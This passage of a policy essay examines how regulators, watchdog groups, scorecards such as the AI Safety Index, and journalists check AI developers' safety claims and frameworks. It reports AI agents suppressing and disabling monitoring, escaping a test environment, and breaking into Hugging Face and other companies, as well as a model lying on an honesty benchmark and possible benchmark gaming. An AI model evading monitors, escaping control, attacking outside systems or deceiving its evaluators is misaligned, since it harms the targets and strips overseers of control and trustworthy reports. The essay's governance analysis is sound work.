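Incidents have prompted most official action so far. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and soon served a subpoena about other cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

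The European Commission came closest to routinely checking developers' claims. By October 9 it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, on copyright as well as safety. It asked what safeguards they had, how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on sale. A regulator could ask a developer these questions in any year and check the answers against the system card, although this time the questions came after a summer of alarming news.

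On November 6, in response to AI incidents, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many had occurred and which had happened in Europe. The companies had been filing incident reports, as the law requires, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said these did not give an overall picture. She told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

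The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry began in the summer. The agency has not said what prompted it or whether it has found a violation.

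Other cases stem from harm to users. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states, seven Republicans and one Democrat, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading parents about how safe ChatGPT was for children. Arkansas is also asking a court to restrict advanced testing until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The Kansas complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, also lists rogue behaviour that OpenAI had "recently admitted".

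None of these actions appears to have started because an official found a mistake in a system card. British legislators wrote to Google about its reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they had no power to make the company answer. A watchdog group complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but no penalty under that law seems to have followed by December 2026.

Published reports mattered more once a case was under way. When California sued OpenAI on November 16, Bonta used the company's own publications to argue that its safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. In a publication a month later, its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered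 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how the complaint uses both publications.

OpenAI also told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state said this was more than the company had made public and more than outside researchers had discovered, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI counted these incidents itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The company replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

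California brought the case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The choice makes sense because SB 53 covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the company's framework, and a company can also mislead people about smaller dangers. The penalties under the general laws are low. The state has asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court might count violations quite differently, but OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's requests for a court order to change how it works and for the profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

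### Why officials tend to wait

Officials who doubt the risk rating in a developer's new system card may have more reason to wait than to object. Objecting means arguing with a company that has far more experts than they do, and if they are right and the company fixes the problem, no incident follows and few people notice. If they wait until something goes wrong, they have an incident to point to and a public that wants action. They may be blamed for missing the warning, but they share that blame with everyone else who had the same document.

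If an official is the only outsider to receive a confidential report, she can't share the blame for ignoring its warnings. She therefore has a stronger reason to act on it than on a published report, but also a reason to prefer reports that are short and general.

After an incident, American attorneys general have strong reasons to act quickly. Many are elected, and Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* points out that voters now care about AI. In a recent poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that thirteen new state attorneys general take office in January 2027 and that some of them campaigned on issues such as AI safety.

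Regulators and legislators also face pressure in the other direction, especially in California. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. He worried that it would keep minors from using AI at all. Activists gave more weight to lobbying and companies' threats to leave the state in explaining the veto, according to Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don’t flee* (2025).

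Bonta sued anyway, and an attorney general may find it easier to sue a large taxpayer because he does not have to balance the state budget. State officials also face opposition from President Trump, who signed an order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. Yet the FTC opened its inquiry while Trump was president, so political pressure alone does not predict who will act.

A lack of technical staff may be a more lasting obstacle. In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws, and was still hiring its lawyers. *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reports that California's attorney general has planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The EU's AI Office can consult a panel of independent scientists that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua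 Bengio.

Regulators and legislators all recruit from a small pool. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most people able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. The federal government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

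Shortages like these push officials towards cases that lawyers can handle. A lawyer can show that a company promised to monitor its agents and then didn't, but it takes a virologist to show that a model is more dangerous than its developer claims. New York and California have both asked people with inside knowledge to come forward, which is a cheap way to get expertise. But neither appeal comes with rewards comparable to those that drew so many health care employees to report fraud.

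### When a promise becomes enforceable

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. SB 53 legally requires large developers to have a framework and follow it. General consumer law already gave some legal force to public promises, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers.

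Officials have found new kinds of promises to enforce, including a company's charitable mission. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with a mission to develop AI safely, and in 2025 it needed approval from California and Delaware to restructure. After the deaths of ChatGPT users, the two states' attorneys general wrote to the company that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) quotes the letter.

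SB 53 makes careful reading of public documents more valuable, because a mismatch between a system card and a framework could now be evidence of a violation rather than just grounds for criticism. One added word, like the "frontier" that Anthropic inserted into its commitment about future models, could decide whether a company has kept its promise.

SB 53 enforces whatever the company chose to promise. Suppose one developer commits to pause a release if a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, and its rival commits only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release models that reach the score, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the danger is the same. This gives every developer a reason to promise less.

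SB 53 limits the problem a little. A framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. A company that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. However, the law sets no minimum for the thresholds. It leaves readers to judge whether a framework has become too weak, and they can object but can't enforce anything.

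Lawsuits that rely on a company's own disclosures raise a similar worry. OpenAI published reports about its agents' misbehaviour, and California quoted them in its complaint. A rival might conclude that it is safer to publish less. Participants in Kawakami and colleagues' interviews thought that company lawyers already reasoned this way. But California mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading people, so the lawsuit could encourage publication if fuller disclosure became the best defence. The effect depends largely on whether a court counts OpenAI's reports in the company's favour.

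### Confidential reports and public ones

There are good reasons to let companies report to officials privately. An incident report may describe an unfixed security hole, and a biological risk assessment may contain information that would help an attacker. Companies are also likely to be more candid when competitors and journalists can't read what they write. They sometimes fight public disclosure. In December 2025 the developer xAI sued to block a California law that requires companies to publish information about their training data. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

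Private reports to officials could replace public ones. SB 53 requires summaries of a company's risk assessments, and a developer could probably comply with a document much shorter than Anthropic's 210-page system cards. If officials already receive the details, a company can argue that it has no reason to publish them. Researchers would then lose the material they need to check the company's conclusions, and only an agency with few technical staff and reasons to delay acting could still check them.

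Virkkunen's account shows why this would hurt regulators too. The Commission had a confidential reporting system backed by the threat of large fines, yet it still learned about some incidents from newspapers. A regulator who has only the company's report can't easily tell what is missing from it. Journalists and researchers working from public information give the regulator something to compare the report with.

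The public learned from California's lawsuit that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If Attorney General Rob Bonta had settled quietly or lost interest, the number might have stayed in his files. The annual totals that California will publish from 2027 are meant to help with this, but they will not name companies, so customers could not use them to choose between developers.

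SB 53 contains one useful compromise on redaction. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can at least see where the gaps are, and the company knows that an investigator who becomes suspicious later can demand the original and compare it with the published version.

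### Licensed reviewers and the White House accord

If governments can't hire enough experts, they could license private organisations to do the reviewing. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organisations to do this. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, but these organisations would go further and judge whether the framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. That would also address the problem of companies making weak promises.

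Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for the bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this approach, and Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. They argue that the public knows about the incidents of 2026 mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic did not learn that its models had broken into three outside companies until months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. They also argue that a paid market for verification would attract engineers and auditors to work outside the developers, and that insurers could use the results to price the risk.

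Anthropic had all the logs and did not notice three break-ins for months, so an outside reviewer who visits once a year might have missed them too. A reviewer would need the right to search the records and a reason to search them thoroughly.

Freedman and Hadfield offer financial audits as a model for licensed verifiers. The weak point of this model is that auditors risk losing a client when they expose a problem. A verifier that depends on developers for its income would face the same risk, and developers would have reason to choose the most lenient one. Auditors uncovered more fraud once the rules became stricter after Enron, so the terms of the licence could make a large difference. It would help if the government assigned the verifier, or if a verifier could lose its licence for missing something obvious.

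Freedman and Hadfield think that organisations such as METR, together with security and audit firms, already have much of the expertise needed for verification, but Hatheway's figures suggest that most of it is inside the developers. Both could be right for a while, since a few organisations can review a few companies. Even with licensing, the government would need enough experts of its own to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

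Californian legislators have proposed two forms of state oversight for private AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some legal protection if those models injured someone. This would have given developers a reason to submit to review, but if the certifier made a mistake, the injured person would bear the loss. AB 1405, from assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by them. A register would cost little and make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not oblige developers to hire good ones.

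On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a set of voluntary standards. Its advantages are that it took effect without a vote in Congress and includes competing companies. A company that adds safeguards has less reason to fear being undercut if its rivals have promised to do the same.

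One objection to the accord is that nobody can enforce it. Hatheway criticised an earlier White House plan to examine models before release on similar grounds, because a bad result would not necessarily have stopped the release. The accord could also help the companies argue that state laws are unnecessary, and the president already wants fewer of them. A signatory that ignored the accord might still face a claim that it had deceived the public, as OpenAI now does in California. But a prosecutor would have to show what the company had promised, which would be difficult because "robust" is so vague.

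## Watchdog groups and scorecards

Watchdog groups can't fine a developer or demand its records, so they depend on publicity. Some publish scorecards that grade all the large developers. Others compare a company's safety framework with what the company did at a particular release, and take any mismatch to the press or an official.

### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known scorecard. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published the fourth edition, which covers nine developers, in July 2026.

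Its staff started with 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). One indicator is whether independent experts can test a model before its release, and another is how well a company protects whistleblowers. The staff then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from system cards, company policies, research papers, news reports and safety benchmarks that other organisations run.

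They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that public documents rarely cover, such as its financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside reviewers, all volunteers, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They graded against absolute standards, so all the companies could pass or all could fail. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing while another looked mostly at the company's legal structure. Staff averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

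Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (both C), Meta 1.32 (D+), Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 (both D-). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

Letter grades can make small differences look important. The institute seems to round down, since a B- starts at 2.7 and Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 missed a C+ by 0.02 and is a C in the report's tables, although one line of the report lists it as a C+. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from a C to a B, the domain score would rise by 0.33 and the overall score by about 0.06, more than either Anthropic or OpenAI needed to reach the next grade. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

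### From Meta's evidence to a D+

To grade Meta on risk assessment, for example, the reviewers received a summary of Meta's own safety report on its model Muse Spark. Meta found that the model without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". It ran the sensitive tests on isolated computers without external tools, so the results were a lower bound on what the model could do. Meta rated the cybersecurity risk as moderate after tests that included hacking challenges and social engineering (tricking people into giving an attacker access).

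The reviewers gave Meta a D+ in this domain, recognising that it had run more tests than before but noting that it had not tested for manipulation. Mistral got an F, and its entry in the summary was "Not Mentioned" under both biological and cybersecurity risk. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got only a C+. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and the reviewers found that none had run controlled trials of how much the graded model helps people cause harm.

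For the Index's risk assessment grade, reviewers judged whether Meta had run the right kinds of tests and explained them well. Nobody tested Muse Spark for the grade, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Meta's grade in this domain would have been the same if its safeguards worked much less well than it reported. The grade is useful for judging Meta's choice and explanation of tests, but it doesn't check the measured results.

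Some of Meta's other grades depend more on its conduct. It got a D- for current harms, where a reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. It got a D+ for governance. Reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Its safety framework got a C-. Reviewers liked its analysis of how attackers might use a model, but Meta had not disclosed its thresholds and had given its board no power over releases. Meta also got a D+ for information sharing and an F for existential safety, which covers plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

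These grades averaged 1.32. Meta rose from a D in the previous edition to a D+, and from sixth place to fourth. A reader who sees only the D+ can't tell whether Meta tests its models badly, writes weak policies or treats its critics harshly. The domain grades and comments make this much clearer.

### Grading disclosure and grading promises

Other scorecards measure fewer things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures only disclosure. Its 100 yes-or-no items cover topics such as where a developer got its training data and how people use its model. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and the average for the other twelve companies was about 36. A developer can earn a point by disclosing something unflattering, so IBM's score shows that it is open but doesn't show that its models are safe.

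The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell sharply in 2025, but the fall may not mean that companies became more secretive. For 2025, the researchers added items on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use. They also started to grade Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Both changes can lower the average. For example, if ten companies score 50 and three newcomers score 15, the average falls from 50 to about 42. A fair measure of the trend would apply the same items to the same companies in both years.

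SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, grades AI companies' published safety commitments. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies and addresses risks, how it sets thresholds, and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

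The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four headings and some of its evidence when grading safety frameworks, but its own reviewers decide the grades. They gave Anthropic a B-, which seems much better than SaferAI's 35%. Some frameworks changed between the two assessments, but much of the gap probably comes from the different standards used. SaferAI's researchers compared the frameworks with mature safety practice criterion by criterion, while the Institute's reviewers made an overall judgement. SaferAI's approach makes it easier to find the exact point of disagreement, but it can also give a company credit for a long list of well-written procedures that it never follows.

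| Project | What it measures | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure | 100 yes-or-no items | Average of 40.69 out of 100 |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | Promises | 65 criteria | 8% to 35% |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Disclosure, promises and some conduct | Reviewers' judgement on 37 indicators | 0.33 to 2.66, where an A is 4.0 |
| The Midas Project | Whether conduct matches promises | Comparison of documents, one case at a time | Allegations, not scores |

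### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project is a nonprofit that tracks changes to developers' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Its best-known case began with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because it had no definite proof that the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out after the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations.

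OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, links this rating to extra safeguards. Some protect against customers who want to use the model for attacks. Others apply when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale, and protect against it deceiving them, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

The Midas Project compared OpenAI's system card with its framework and concluded that OpenAI had not put the safeguards against misalignment in place. The card's introduction mentions "activating the associated safeguards", but much later OpenAI explains that it monitors internal use of the model only after the fact. It accepts that this monitoring does not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a report on internal safeguards.

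In the same part of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that readers could think any model with a High cybersecurity rating needed the internal safeguards. It had meant to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI promised to make this clearer in future versions.

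*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation on February 10. SB 53, which had been in force for about six weeks, required OpenAI to follow its own framework. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards the framework required. In response to the note about wording, it argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

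OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had been through the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", which are tests of related abilities. Internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this conclusion.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that can hack but can't sustain a plan for long is less likely to succeed in escaping or sabotaging research. But the legal question is what the published framework required, and several outside readers did not find its wording ambiguous. They included Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler.

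OpenAI also treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model was highly capable at hacking, so it assumed the model was. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but assumed the model lacked that ability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. This seems a stronger argument than the one about grammar, although proxy tests and expert opinion are still evidence, and a court might accept them.

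OpenAI chose to explain what the old version of its framework had meant, although SB 53 allowed it to change the framework and publish its reasons. If officials always accept such explanations, developers will have little reason to write precise promises.

### What happened after the complaint

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, the office does not seem to have announced a finding for or against OpenAI on the February complaint. Brittney Gallagher describes the case for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

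After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in internal use. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

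This resembles the weakness OpenAI described in February, monitoring that finds problems after they happen. The Midas Project had drawn attention to it five months before the attack. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on different, experimental models in a research environment. The safeguards at issue in February might not have stopped them, so the attack doesn't show whether OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's lawsuit relies on other laws and doesn't depend on the answer.

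In September the Midas Project made new allegations that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers.

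OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework does not cover loss of control. The missing tiers may therefore matter, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment that summer.

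The September allegation is also easier to check than the February one. Anyone can search a system card for a risk tier, but the February allegation depends on how a sentence is interpreted and on a quality that OpenAI has no robust way to measure.

### Mismatches at other developers

The Midas Project has made similar comparisons for other companies, and Gallagher describes several. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it works as an agent, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the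 limit. An outsider can't tell from that number whether xAI made the model more honest in general or only trained it to do better on the benchmark.

Google's case is less clear. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Based on the timing and the scores, the Midas Project suspects that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along, which Google could confirm or rule out from its records.

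Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. If that is right, Anthropic could weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking SB 53. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the compliance document would probably find that it had, but would learn little about safety.

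### What the groups stand to gain

The people who run these projects mostly want AI developers to be more careful, and many also want stricter laws. The Future of Life Institute presents the Index as a way to counter commercial pressure by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". These groups therefore have more reason to expose a broken promise than an academic who needs a publishable result does. This helps explain why they do checks that customers and officials don't do.

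Watchdog groups that depend on donations have more reason to look for faults than to confirm that a company has done well, because they have to show donors that they are having an effect. A newspaper story about a violation is better evidence of that than a month spent finding that a developer kept its word. Donors who worry about AI may also prefer severe grades. Readers are therefore likely to hear more about failures than successes, though this doesn't mean that any particular allegation is false.

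The press can cover a claim before anyone has tested it. Fortune published its story on GPT-5.3-Codex five days after the system card appeared. It updated the story the same day, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

Watchdogs can criticize companies more freely than an evaluator like METR because they have little access to lose. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law without risking a testing agreement. The Future of Life Institute is a partial exception because it wants companies to answer its survey. Answering counts as one of the ten indicators for information sharing, which gives the institute some leverage, but a company that expects a bad grade may decide that the credit isn't worth the work.

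The work also depends on a few people. AI Lab Watch, a tracker that Zach Stein-Perlman built, was last updated in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still uses the tracker's list of safety research but had to add the newer papers itself.

### Objections to the grades

One objection to the AI Safety Index is that its weights are subjective. Its six domains count equally, so the four indicators for existential safety affect the final score as much as the ten for information sharing. Some indicators also involve political values. The 2026 edition added one on military use of AI, and a reviewer criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Someone who thinks democracies need advanced military AI could accept the same facts and give a higher grade.

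Fixed weights would still require judgement, because somebody would have to choose them, but readers could see the choices and recalculate the scores with different weights. The institute could get much of this benefit by publishing each reviewer's grades without names.

The reviewers' policy commitments are a more serious concern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. The institute selected the panel for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but a reviewer with no financial conflicts can still have a strong view about one of the companies.

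The choice of indicators has the same problem. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute lists this statement among its own projects, so a company can improve its record on the scorecard by supporting the institute's campaign. That is hard to defend in an assessment that the institute calls impartial, although it is only one indicator of 37.

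A group's opinions matter less when others can repeat its work. Anyone can compare OpenAI's framework with the system card to judge whether the Midas Project read them correctly. But the published evidence doesn't let people outside the institute work out why OpenAI scored 2.28 rather than 2.5, so the Index's evidence sheets are more useful than its grades for checking.

Mistral objects that the Index is a poor fit for companies like itself. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can run the models on their own computers and add their own safety controls. It told Axios that it would be risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on this.

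Mistral has a point about scrutiny, since an outsider can test an open model without the developer's permission, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Some indicators also suit closed models better, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release or answer a survey. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

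Critics can also say that scorecards reward paperwork. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't publish its good ones. It gives some credit for signing voluntary commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, so the institute can't assess it.

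The institute's written findings on OpenAI were more useful than the C+ it gave the company, which showed only that OpenAI was among the best. The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broad set of tests and its work with outside evaluators. In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers learned from OpenAI's answers about external testing that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The report recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins.

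### Whether grades change what developers do

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He said more than half of the companies now answer it, up from little or no interest at first. Tegmark is well placed to hear from the companies, but he also has an incentive to believe that the Index works.

The participation figures only partly support him. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies took part in the winter 2025 edition. Five of nine took part in summer 2026, so the share fell from 63% to 56%. xAI stopped answering, and its grade dropped from a D to an F. The institute has reason to celebrate the early growth, but participation had stopped rising by 2026.

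Answering a survey is a small change, and it matters most when it gives the public information they would not otherwise have, such as OpenAI's account of when outsiders tested its models. Meta and Google DeepMind also gave details, in the survey or in related published policies, of how staff can raise concerns, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full whistleblowing policy. These are real gains in disclosure, and asking companies directly and grading their answers plausibly helped to produce them.

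The effect of scorecards on safety frameworks is harder to show. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks before the summer 2026 edition. Scorecards are meant to prompt such changes, but California had just made these frameworks compulsory for large developers, and European enforcement was due to begin in August. The institute itself links the updates to these deadlines. Meta also had new leadership, which could explain both its more serious treatment of the risks and its better grade.

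However, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic still came first in the Index after this change. A company may care about its grade and still decide that a slightly better one isn't worth the cost of a pause.

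The Wisconsin hospital study gives some reason to think that public grades can work through reputation. The AI Safety Index meets two of the conditions that Hibbard and colleagues set for this, since its letter grades make the best and worst performers obvious and it comes out twice a year. It is much less clear that the Index reaches a wide public, which is the third condition. Most chatbot users have probably never heard of it, whereas a hospital serves a local population that may remember its bad rating.

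The researchers in Wisconsin were also able to compare hospitals with public ratings to hospitals without them. Nobody has a similar comparison for AI, because the institute grades nearly all the leading developers and the new laws apply to many of them at the same time. Researchers could get better evidence by asking companies in advance which changes they plan to make, then checking whether they make additional changes after the grades come out. They could also compare practices that the Index grades but no law requires with practices that it doesn't grade.

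Mistral received its first grade, an F, in July 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine it a month later. If Mistral publishes a safety framework before the next edition, either or both may have been part of the reason.

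## Journalists and independent commentators

Watchdog groups need publicity for their findings, and many people learned of the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI through the press. Reporters also look for their own stories in system cards, or notice that a card is missing. A card can contain hundreds of claims, and most of the public will hear only about the few that journalists report.

### What a reporter can check before a deadline

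A reporter who gets a 200-page system card on the morning of a launch can't re-run its tests, and may have only a few hours to write. The condition for a worthwhile check, p × G > C, predicts much of what she will do with the card. For her, C is mostly time, and she needs a claim that the company can't easily deny.

A missing document is easy for a journalist to confirm. She can look for it on the company's website, ask the press office where it is, and be almost certain of her facts within a day. A broken promise takes longer because she has to find the promise and decide whether it covers the case, but she can then print the promise next to what the company did. An alarming anecdote from the card is the easiest of the three, because the developer has already vouched for it and she only has to quote it accurately.

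A weak evaluation is much harder to report. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives the example of a Google DeepMind test of AI research ability. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts at each task. That difference could matter more than anything else in the report. But a journalist would have to explain why the number of attempts matters and work out which method suits the risk, and the company's experts might have a reasonable answer.

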